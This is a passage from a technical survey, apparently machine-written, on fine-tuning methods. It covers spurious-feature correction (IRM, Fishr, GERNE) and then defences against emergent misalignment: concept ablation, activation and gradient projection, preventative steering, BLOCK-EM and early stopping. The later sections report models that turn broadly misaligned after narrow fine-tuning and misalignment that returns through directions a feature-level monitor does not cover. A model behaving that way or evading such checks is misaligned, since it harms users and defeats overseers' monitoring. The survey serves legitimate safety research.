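The mask is much less effective against a spurious feature that all the environments share. In the example with two environments, suppose that the network uses only the spurious feature, with a weight that starts at zero. The gradients are −1.6 in A and −0.8 in B, so their signs agree and the mask allows the update. The signs disagree only once the weight exceeds 0.4, so the mask stops the weight there, a third below the 0.6 that ordinary training would reach. If the correlation were 0.8 in both environments, the mask would never block an update,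 and the IRM penalty on the best spurious predictor would be zero. For instance, if every hospital used a portable scanner for its sickest patients, comparing hospitals could not show that the scanner's traces were spurious. Group labels could, provided that someone had recorded which scanner was used and there were some exceptions to the pattern.

The mask can also stall training. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes "dead zones", where the environments' gradients disagree and the weights stop moving before they reach a good solution. It proposes a modified mask that avoids them in a small example.

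Other methods add a penalty instead of blocking updates. One, called IGA, shrinks the distance between the environments' average gradients, and another, called Fish, increases their inner product. Ramé and colleagues object that averages discard how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Their method, Fishr, computes the variance $v_e$ of these gradients in each environment, separately for every weight, and penalises differences from the mean variance $\bar v$:

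$$L_{\text{Fishr}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_e\lVert v_e - \bar v\rVert^2$$

Suppose two examples in A both give a gradient of 1 for some weight, while two examples in B give −1 and 3. The average is 1 in both environments, so IGA would detect no difference, but the variances are 0 and 8. The variances can differ in this way when a network relies confidently on a spurious feature. Examples where that feature points to the wrong label produce much larger gradients than the others, and an environment with more of them usually has a wider spread. Ramé and colleagues also argue that matching the variances makes the loss, and its curvature around the final weights, similar across environments.

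Fishr was compared with IRM and ordinary training on a two-label version of Coloured MNIST. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training environment and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, a network that judges only by shape can score at most 75%. Ordinary training scored 14.0%, IRM 65.6% and Fishr 71.2%, even though Fishr used settings tuned for IRM. The squared difference between the two environments' training losses also fell, from 0.01 to about 0.000004.

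### A stricter comparison

Many early papers reported gains over ordinary training, but they differed in how carefully they tuned each method. To make the comparison fairer, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark called DomainBed, which gives every method the same datasets and number of training steps, and 20 combinations of settings to try. According to Ramé and colleagues, none of the methods then available did significantly better than well-tuned ordinary training.

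Ramé and colleagues later ran the benchmark with newer methods. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent on Coloured MNIST, and the mean of its reported accuracies on the five datasets of real images. CORAL is an older method that matches the covariance of activations across environments and does not use gradients.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Mean of five real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8 | 65.0 |
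| IRM | 67.7 | 60.6 |
| Group DRO | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 63.3 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 65.7 |

IRM gains ten points on Coloured MNIST but loses more than four on real images, though over half of that loss comes from DomainNet alone. Fishr is the only gradient method that beats ordinary training on average on the real datasets, by 0.7 points, and it is practically level with CORAL. This comparison is generous because each method's settings were chosen to do best on held-out data from the test environment, and in practice nobody has such data for a hospital the model hasn't yet encountered.

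The benchmark also tests more than the correction of spurious features. Coloured MNIST varies the correlation between colour and label, but most of the real datasets vary the kind of image, for example from photographs to drawings, so a method for removing unstable correlations may have little to remove there. The results are strong evidence against using IRM or the AND-mask as a general remedy for unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence against using them when a known correlation varies between environments.

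### Gradient extrapolation

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, return to group labels with a method called GERNE. Each training step draws two batches. The biased batch reflects the proportions in the data, with loss $L_b$, and the less biased one contains more examples from the rare groups, with loss $L_{lb}$. The update follows the difference between their gradients beyond the less biased batch:

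$$g = \nabla_\theta L_{lb} + \beta\,(\nabla_\theta L_{lb} - \nabla_\theta L_b)$$

Because gradients add, this is equivalent on average to training on a batch with different proportions. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of its class, the spurious feature has $A$ possible values, and $c$ is the degree of balancing in the less biased batch, the group's effective share is

$$\alpha + c\,(\beta+1)\left(\frac1A - \alpha\right)$$

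Suppose that 5% of a class lacks a binary spurious feature, and $c = 0.5$. The less biased batch then contains 27.5% of such examples. On average, setting $\beta = 1$ is equivalent to using a batch with 50% of them, and $\beta = 2$ to using one with 72.5%. $\beta$ has an upper limit, above which the common group's share becomes negative and training pushes up the loss on that group's examples. On a version of Coloured MNIST with ten colours and 0.5% exceptions, this limit was 1.22. Training became more erratic at 1.2 and diverged above the limit.

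GERNE therefore differs from ordinary resampling mainly in that it can overrepresent a rare group and control how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. The benefit differed between datasets. On the coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, GERNE scored 77.8% and balanced sampling 77.7%. When the task was to judge age from photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature, accuracy on the rare groups was 69.8% with balanced sampling and 77.1% with GERNE.

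Asaad and colleagues also tested GERNE with fewer labels. When the training set had none, they first trained an ordinary network and treated the examples it was least confident about as the rare group. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for ordinary training, then for GERNE.

| Group labels available for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 69.1 / 90.2 | 62.6 / 92.0 | 63.7 / 74.7 |
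| Validation only | 69.1 / 90.2 | 57.6 / 86.3 | 63.2 / 71.0 |
| Neither | 69.1 / 89.9 | 57.6 / 74.2 | 63.2 / 63.1 |

With full labels, last-layer retraining was slightly better on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, and worse on the other two datasets. Without any group labels, the gain on CivilComments disappeared, and accuracy on CelebA was 12 points lower than with validation labels. Asaad and colleagues attribute the CelebA drop to how they chose settings without group labels. They picked the settings that did best on the worst class, and because most blond people in the validation data are women, this favours networks that do poorly on blond men.

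### Where these methods now stand

Research on environments has become more unified, but its gains have not grown much. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) proves that IRM, gradient matching and curvature matching all reduce terms in the same upper bound on the loss in a new environment. Its method matches both gradients and curvature, but only for the last layer, where exact formulas make the calculation practical.

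The proof applies only when the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. In the two-environment example, any mixture of A and B has a spurious correlation between 0.4 and 0.8. The bound therefore doesn't cover the environment where the correlation is −0.8, even though this kind of reversal does the most damage.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned small vision transformers on five of the DomainBed datasets, again choosing settings on data from the test environment. On Coloured MNIST, accuracy was 54.5% with ordinary training, 62.0% with Fishr and 62.5% with their method. On the three sets of real images, the averages were 64.5%, 65.4% and 65.8%, in the same order. Much as in 2021, there was a clear gain when a correlation changed sharply and a gain of about one point otherwise. In a separate test, they fitted only a linear classifier to CelebA features from a large pretrained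 model. Worst-group accuracy was 72.2% with ordinary training, 69.6% with Fishr and 74.2% with their method.

Other recent papers address problems with the training process. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* that matching gradients makes them fluctuate between environments and requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. They keep the combined gradient close to the one from ordinary training. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) adds random noise to the update, with more noise when the environments' gradients disagree. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) criticises most earlier work for overlooking that some weights learn faster, or generalise better, than others. None of these changes can identify a spurious feature that is equally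 reliable in every training environment.

Methods that use group labels remain the standard for comparison. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the upper bound for correcting spurious features, but calls the labelling impractical. The upper bound roughly holds on the usual benchmarks. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies of over 88% on CelebA for both Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Its own method, which uses no group labels and generates extra images for underrepresented clusters, reached 85.7%, compared with 44.6% for ordinary training. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it scored 79.1%, about six points above last-layer retraining, so the upper bound is not strict.

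Small differences in these rankings mean little, because results for the same method vary between papers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the original paper, 89.9% in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, and 78.6% in the one by Asaad and colleagues. Having group labels for choosing settings can also matter more than the method. JTT, for example, gives extra weight to the training examples that a first network misclassified. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when group labels guided the choice of settings and 40.6% when they did not.

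## Removing a concept from activations or gradients during fine-tuning

Group and environment labels cannot correct emergent misalignment, because the unwanted concept fits every training example. If developers have found a direction for that concept, however, they can project it out of the activations or the training gradient during fine-tuning. They can also use preventative steering, which adds the direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Projecting the direction out and adding it have both reduced emergent misalignment, although they sound like opposites.

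### What each operation does to a training step

Let $u$ be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. An earlier weight matrix $V$ produces the activation $a = Vx$ from its input $x$, and a later matrix $W$ turns the activation into $z = Wa$. Write $\delta$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector that $W$ receives, and $r$ for its derivative with respect to $z$. Projection multiplies a vector by

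$$P = I - uu^\top$$

which subtracts the component along $u$ and leaves the rest. The operations change a training step as follows:

| Operation | $W$ receives | Gradient for $V$ | Gradient for $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ | $\delta x^\top$ | $r a^\top$ |
| Project the activations | $Pa$ | $P\delta x^\top$ | $r (Pa)^\top$ |
| Project the gradient of $V$ | $a$ | $P\delta x^\top$ | $r a^\top$ |
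| Add the direction | $a + \alpha u$ | $\delta x^\top$ | $r (a+\alpha u)^\top$ |

Projecting the activations restricts how training changes both $V$ and $W$. The backward pass also multiplies the derivative by $P$, so training doesn't push $V$ to produce more or less of the concept. The gradient for $W$, multiplied by $u$, is $r\,(Pa\cdot u) = 0$, so a plain gradient step leaves $W$'s response to $u$ unchanged, and that response is still there when developers remove the projection after training. With Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, $W$'s response is only approximately unchanged.

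Projecting only the gradient of $V$ does not restrict $W$. For example, suppose the activation is $(2,1)$, the concept direction is $u=(1,0)$, and a single readout $w=(0,1)$ gives an output of 1. If the training target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the error is −2 and the gradient for the readout is $-2\times(2,1)=(-4,-2)$. A step of size 0.1 changes the readout to $(0.4,\,1.2)$. If the activation stays the same, the output rises from 1 to 2, and 0.8 of that rise comes through the concept. Filtering the gradient of $V$ cannot prevent this, because the activation already had a component of 2 along $u$ and the update to $w$ gave that component a nonzero weight. With activation projection, the readout receives $(0,1)$ and becomes $(0,\,1.2)$, so its weight on the concept stays at zero.

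In this small example, one could also filter the readout's gradient. In a deep network, many matrices take the same activation as input, and later layers can rebuild the concept from other directions, so a filter would have to cover all of these routes. The example shows one way gradient projection can fail, but none of the experiments below establishes it as the cause.

Adding the direction changes the vector that the network uses to compute the loss. Suppose the readout is $(0.5,\,1)$, so that it already responds to the concept. The output is 2 and the target is still 3. Adding $2u$ raises the output to 3, which leaves no error, so no weight changes. When the developers stop adding $2u$, the output returns to 2. In practice, fitting the data also requires changes that adding the direction cannot produce, and the weights still learn those.

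With the original readout $(0,1)$, however, adding $2u$ leaves the output at 1 and doubles the readout's gradient along the concept from −4 to −8, so the model would learn to use the concept faster. Preventative steering therefore works only if later layers already respond to the direction in the way the training data reward.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) projects unwanted concepts out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues designed it for cases where developers cannot correct the training data, for instance because the model behaves well whenever they test it (*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

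In one version, researchers fine-tune the model as usual, then apply *principal component analysis* (PCA) to the differences between its activations before and after, to find the directions along which those differences vary most. Another version uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as the directions. In both, a person reads the texts that score highest on each direction and picks out the unwanted directions, such as those that respond to violence, secrets or illegal activity. The researchers then fine-tune the original model with those directions projected out of its activations, and run the finished model without any projection. They can choose the directions using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts, without having seen the harmful answers.

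When the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the PCA version reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. The post's introduction gives a 10-fold reduction, which matches neither model. Using SAE features also reduced misaligned answers, but by less. The models could still write insecure code, so the projection had separated that narrow behaviour from the broader misalignment.

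To check whether the CAFT models were less misaligned only because they had learned less, kh4dien and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models when both were equally likely to write vulnerable code. Removing directions chosen by a person also reduced misalignment more than removing random or top-ranked directions. According to Nadaf's account of the full paper, removing the leading principal components without human selection destroyed performance on the intended task.

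The other two tasks had a spurious correlation that held in every training example and reversed in testing. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore the link between gender and profession. In the other, it saw two multiple-choice questions together, on subjects such as sport or grammar, and had to learn to ignore one of them. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised wrongly on the pronoun task and on most combinations of questions. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and this time SAE features worked better than PCA.

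CAFT can help when the correlation has no exceptions, unlike group weights and spectral decoupling, because the person who selects the directions supplies information that the training data lacks. It failed when the two questions concerned subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because kh4dien and colleagues found it hard to isolate separate features for such closely related concepts.

Selecting directions also takes a lot of manual work, and automated labelling did not do as well. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues think adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better. Nadaf notes that, in their own results, adding 100 harmless completions to the training data was enough to reach the same outcome. The case for CAFT is therefore strongest when developers cannot add such examples or do not know which ones they need.

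### Projecting activations and gradients in the same model

Nadaf tested both kinds of projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Nadaf found the directions by running the original model on identical text under contrasting prompts, so no misaligned model was needed. At each of three layers, the directions formed a "persona" subspace of up to four dimensions within the 5,120-dimensional activation space. Training used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix.

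The gradient experiment filtered the updates to $B$, the factor that determines what a matrix can write into the activations:

$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B$$

The columns of $U$ are up to 12 directions, taken from the three layers together. The table shows how often a judge model rated answers as broadly misaligned, and how often the fine-tuned model still gave bad advice on its training subject.

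| Fine-tuning run | Broad misalignment (%) | Bad advice on the training subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of matrix trained, no projection | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Persona subspace projected out of activations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random subspace projected out of activations | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| Two kinds of matrix trained, no filter | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| Persona subspace projected out of the gradient | 26.6 | 81.9 |
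| Gradient restricted to the persona subspace | 11.5 | 50.7 |

Activation projection eliminated broad misalignment across all 2,100 answers from three training runs. Average coherence rose from 86 to 96 out of 100, so the model did not avoid harmful answers by producing nonsense. The same projection reduced misalignment from 25.9% to zero when the training data gave reckless advice about extreme sports.

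The random control matches the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how heavily the model uses them. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona subspace carries considerably more. Nadaf did not test a random subspace that the model uses as much, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from removing the persona in particular and how much from removing any heavily used subspace.

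The projection also failed a condition that Nadaf had set in advance, that the trained behaviour of giving bad advice should survive to within five percentage points. The behaviour disappeared entirely. This is not a problem for a developer who never wanted the bad advice, but it is unclear whether the projection removed a harmful disposition or the ability to represent any bad character. The measurement cannot distinguish the two because it uses the same alignment score as the main result, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will also lower the rate of bad advice. For the same reason, the finding that a harmless fine-tune kept its task under the projection is not very informative.

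Gradient projection changed almost nothing. However, its runs trained only the two kinds of matrix that write directly to the *residual stream*, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, while the activation runs trained seven kinds. Nadaf therefore compares each projection with its own control. These runs don't show what activation projection would do if only those two kinds were trained, or what gradient projection would do if all seven were.

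The difference also limits how far the numerical illustration applies. In the gradient runs, the matrices that read directly from the residual stream were frozen, so they could not learn a new response to the persona directions. A later trained matrix could still learn indirectly, from hidden units that already responded to those directions. Nadaf's interpretation is that the updates that install misalignment lie mostly outside the directions the filter blocks. The run restricted to the blocked directions only partly supports this. It produced less misalignment than normal fine-tuning, but 11.5% is well above zero, so updates in those directions can produce some misalignment.

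A better choice of weight directions may help a little. Nadaf built another subspace from the weight changes of three models that were already misaligned, and prevented a new fine-tune from writing into it. This constraint lowered the average *margin* (the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one) by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random constraint of equal rank, but the evidence was borderline and the judged rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Unlike random constraints, it also made the model much worse at depicting a bad character on request, lowering the margin for such answers from 9.31 to 3.50.

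Goodfire's experience with the pirate features is also evidence against simple gradient projection. Neither source rules out every form of the method, but there is currently little reason to expect the simple form to work.

### Steering away from the concept can backfire

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, strengthens an unwanted trait during training by adding the trait's direction to the model's activations. Subtracting the direction during training can increase the harm it is meant to prevent.

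In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2% of its answers were broadly misaligned. Steering away from the misalignment persona direction throughout training raised the rate to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. The 51% that Nadaf quotes comes from one of those runs. Steering with random directions of equal length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, no higher than in the corresponding unsteered runs, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

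The readout $(0.5,\,1)$ shows how this can happen. Subtracting $2u$ from the activation lowers the output from 2 to 1 and changes the error from −1 to −2, so training pushes harder towards the concept. If the earlier weights adapt until the steered output reaches the target of 3, the output rises to 4 when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, in which the optimiser overcompensates for the subtraction.

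They also tested activation projection on a 32-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they projected out a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. This suggests that projection does not necessarily destroy the narrow behaviour, but the result comes from a single run, and misalignment was rare to begin with.

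It is unclear why projection helped and subtraction did harm. Drake and Eberstadt think the difference depends on the data. They say the harm in insecure code is hidden, and the persona is a shortcut that training can do without. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and in their view the persona is then part of a solution spread across many weights, so training compensates when an intervention acts against it. Nadaf attributes the difference to the operation, since subtraction can push the component along $u$ far below zero, whereas projection stops at zero.

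Nadaf's results favour the second explanation. Projection eliminated the misalignment caused by risky financial advice, which Drake and Eberstadt rate as more explicitly harmful than the medical advice. But the two papers also used different model sizes and fine-tuning methods, and neither compares projection with subtraction during training on the same model and data. Nadaf cites as further support a fall from 21.4% to 9.8% in a model trained on medical advice, but Drake and Eberstadt appear to have applied that projection after training.

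### Preventative steering against other defences

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with four other defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. It used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, on code, law, medicine and security. A good defence had to prevent broad misalignment, keep answers coherent, and still let the model learn both harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour in those datasets.

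Two of the alternatives penalise differences between the trained and original models, one in their predicted probabilities and the other in their activations. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, which resembles preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. The remaining defence, *interleaving*, mixes ordinary examples of helpful answers into the training data.

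Preventative steering prevented emergent misalignment very well in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from written answers, and the model's answers stayed coherent. It also reduced the narrow behaviour, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. This is probably because the model has to produce its own answers while steered and may seldom produce one that earns a reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answers.

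The alternatives also had drawbacks. Penalising changes in the predicted probabilities interfered with an arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's. Inoculation prompting worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model but less well in a 7-billion-parameter one, and it also suppressed the narrow behaviour. Randomly chosen helpful examples did not impede learning, but gave only moderate protection and made answers less coherent.

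The best results overall came from choosing the helpful examples more carefully. For each example, Kaczér and colleagues compare the loss of the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}$, with the average loss of several deliberately misaligned ones, $L_{\text{mis}}$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + c}$$

The small constant $c$ prevents examples with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, so training on it should work against misalignment more than training on an answer to which both kinds of model assign equal probability. Many top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent on general questions, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out.

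The scoring in this method requires misaligned models, but they need not come from the customer's data. The comparison did not include activation projection, so it does not show how CAFT would have compared with preventative steering.

### Effects on refusals

Steering a model towards one trait during training may also change its other behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work supported preventative steering by showing that it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did not examine whether the model still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). During training, they added the vector for that trait at strengths from 0 to 3.

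The next table compares results without steering to results at the greatest steering strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the model fulfilled.

| Data and model | Trait after steering (%) | Attack success (%), without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
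| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |

Without steering, fine-tuning had raised both traits to between 89% and 100%. Even the strongest steering left hallucination, the trait the vector was meant to control, at 70% or more, but greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests. Most of that reduction occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and steering prevented much of that damage.

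With sycophancy, HarmBench and XSTest gave conflicting results. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it began, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Llama did worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so neither measure would have revealed these changes.

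The audit is a reason to test refusals, but it doesn't establish how large the side effects usually are. Tang and colleagues made only one run at each setting, and for Qwen2.5-14B they chose the layer by scaling from the smaller model instead of searching for the best one. They also didn't try steering with a random vector of equal length, so some of the improvement in refusals may not be specific to the hallucination vector.

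### Choosing among the three

Gradient projection has the weakest evidence behind it and should not be the only safeguard. It restricts how chosen weights produce a concept but leaves the concept available to every other layer. Developers who use it would need to consider which weights use the concept as input as well as which ones produce it, and then check that misalignment fell.

Activation projection suits tasks that do not need the concept. Writing insecure code apparently does not require a malicious persona, since models in two studies kept writing it under projection. Giving reckless financial advice may well require something like that persona, since Nadaf's model lost the behaviour completely. Projecting out "reckless advice" would likewise be a poor choice for a model that has to learn to recognise such advice. An advantage of projection is that it has no strength to tune, and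 reversing the sign of $u$ makes no difference.

Preventative steering requires choosing a sign and a strength, and the wrong sign turns it into the intervention that doubled misalignment in the medical model. Developers can check the direction beforehand by measuring how the training loss changes along it. In the numerical example, this slope is −0.5 when the readout already responds to the concept and 0 when the readout ignores it, in which case steering could not help. For insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt measured a slope of −0.52 along the persona direction in the 32-billion-parameter model and about zero along a random direction. The slope for secure code was −0.37, so a negative slope shows that the loss depends on the direction but does not show that the data are harmful.

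For reinforcement learning, the results of Kaczér and colleagues are a reason to avoid preventative steering, or at least to check early that the model is still learning. Preventative steering is easy to try in supervised fine-tuning because it adds one vector to the activations and needs no extra loss term, but developers should run several refusal tests when they try it. If they can change the training data, carefully chosen examples of good behaviour are worth trying before any of the three methods.

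## How training works around a constraint, and what can be changed instead

Developers who block a concept during fine-tuning usually leave the training data unchanged. Training still rewards the outputs that the concept helped produce, so the model may learn another way to produce them. This happened with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method BLOCK-EM, which nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in short training runs but let it return in longer ones. Recovery of a blocked behaviour through directions or layers that the constraint does not cover is called *rerouting*.

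### A penalty on twenty features

BLOCK-EM acts on 20 SAE features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose through steering tests. Some of these features, the set $K^+$, had become stronger in a misaligned model, and the rest, $K^-$, had become weaker. At each token of a training answer, the method compares a feature's activation $z_k$ in the model being trained with its activation $z_k^0$ in a frozen copy of the original model:

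$$L_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^0)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\;z_k^0-z_k)^2$$

Training averages this penalty over the tokens, multiplies it by a strength $\lambda$, and adds the result to the ordinary loss. The penalty is one-sided. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.50 in the original model and 0.51 in the new one, it contributes 0.0001, or 1.3 after multiplying by a $\lambda$ of 13,000. If the activation drops to 0.40 instead, the feature contributes nothing.

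Each run trained the model for one pass, or *epoch*, through 5,900 examples of bad advice on a single subject. Two judge models then rated its answers to 29 general prompts that were not used to choose the features. The test was demanding because the model had to keep giving bad advice on its training subject while behaving well everywhere else.

When the model was trained on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of its general answers were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, where 12% of answers were incoherent. The penalty constrains only the layers up to the 20th, so the later ones can still adapt to the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

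Ustaomeroglu and Qu also reused the 20 features from the financial model while fine-tuning on six other tasks: bad advice on health, law, careers, education and cars, and code with vulnerabilities. With $\lambda$ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the rate at which models gave the bad answers they had been trained to give fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Repeating the whole procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B also greatly reduced misalignment.

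Blocking 42 features drawn from several misaligned models did better still, reducing misalignment by 97.7% and increasing the trained behaviour by 40%. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.1% and 24.7% for the same variant. There is no obvious reason for a penalty to make a model better at its training task, and with only 30 to 100 test prompts per subject, part of the increase may be noise.

Randomly swapping features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ made the penalty much less effective, as did penalising only one of the two sets. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but the three features added at that point did little by themselves. A similar penalty at the last layer was also much less effective, although the SAE for that layer came from a slightly different version of the model.

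BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than four alternatives did, with a similar loss of the trained behaviour. The alternatives were inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering after training, and a penalty on changes in the model's predicted probabilities. This is encouraging, but its designers ran the comparison, and they did not test CAFT or adding good examples to the training data.

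### Why the misalignment came back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two epochs with $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of the general answers were misaligned. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again, and monitoring only those features would not have revealed the misalignment.

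A small calculation shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose a harmful behaviour depends on two features through $m = z_1 + 0.2\,z_2$. Both features start at zero, and training minimises half the squared distance between $m$ and a target of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the remaining distance by

$$1 - 0.1\times(1^2+0.2^2) = 0.896$$

After ten updates, the model has learned 67% of the behaviour. If a penalty holds $z_1$ at zero, each update multiplies the share still unlearned by 0.996. The model then learns only 4% of the behaviour in ten updates, but 87% in 500, all through $z_2$.

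Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return, all of which could be partly true. The SAE features might have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer acted on the right concepts. The layers after the 20th might have learned to produce misalignment without the blocked features. Or the earlier layers might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 with a similar effect, like $z_2$ in the example.

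The evidence that the features kept their meaning is fairly weak. The SAE still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately after two epochs, and earlier studies found that many features keep their function when a base model is trained to follow instructions. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still has the same effect on the rest of the network.

There is better evidence that the later layers are not responsible. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze them for the whole longer run. They also ran the original and misaligned models on the same text and, for each new token, replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20 with the original's (*activation patching*). None of the resulting answers were misaligned or incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers were unchanged, so they evidently needed an abnormal signal from layer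 20 or below to produce misaligned answers.

Patching cannot show whether that signal came from new directions or from old features with a new meaning, since either would be present at layer 20. To look for new directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 features that could still cause and repair misalignment. Their average score was 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Penalising new and old features together kept misalignment lower in every epoch.

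Uncovered directions are therefore the most likely explanation, though the last experiment is less conclusive than it looks because the combined set contained 100 features and the original only 20, and penalising more features generally reduces misalignment. A fairer control would have used 100 features chosen without reference to the model in which misalignment had returned. The larger set also reduced the amount of misalignment that returned but did not eliminate it, so a developer might have to repeat the search several times.

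### Stopping earlier

If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, developers may be able to stop training in between. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one, which excludes damage that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

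By this definition, GPT-4o was misaligned. Only two of the open models were misaligned in both of their training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were misaligned in one of their two runs. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of the model that was not yet significantly misaligned. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the task. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned soon afterwards.

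OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate versions of a model, so for GPT-4o the learning rate was reduced to 3% of its default. The difference between the insecure and secure copies fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Early stopping takes much less work than BLOCK-EM or CAFT because it requires no concept directions and no change to the loss. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, CAFT achieves a better balance between alignment and task performance. Early stopping still requires a broad test of behaviour at each saved version, and in this study it also required a second model trained on good examples. If a test finds no statistically significant misalignment, misalignment may still have begun but be too slight to detect.

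The method failed when the training data were closer to the behaviour being tested. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No model could keep 90% of the task and stay aligned. This is partly because the training data overlap with the test, which includes questions about people's safety. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained mostly on bad advice, so early stopping alone might not have helped in their setting.

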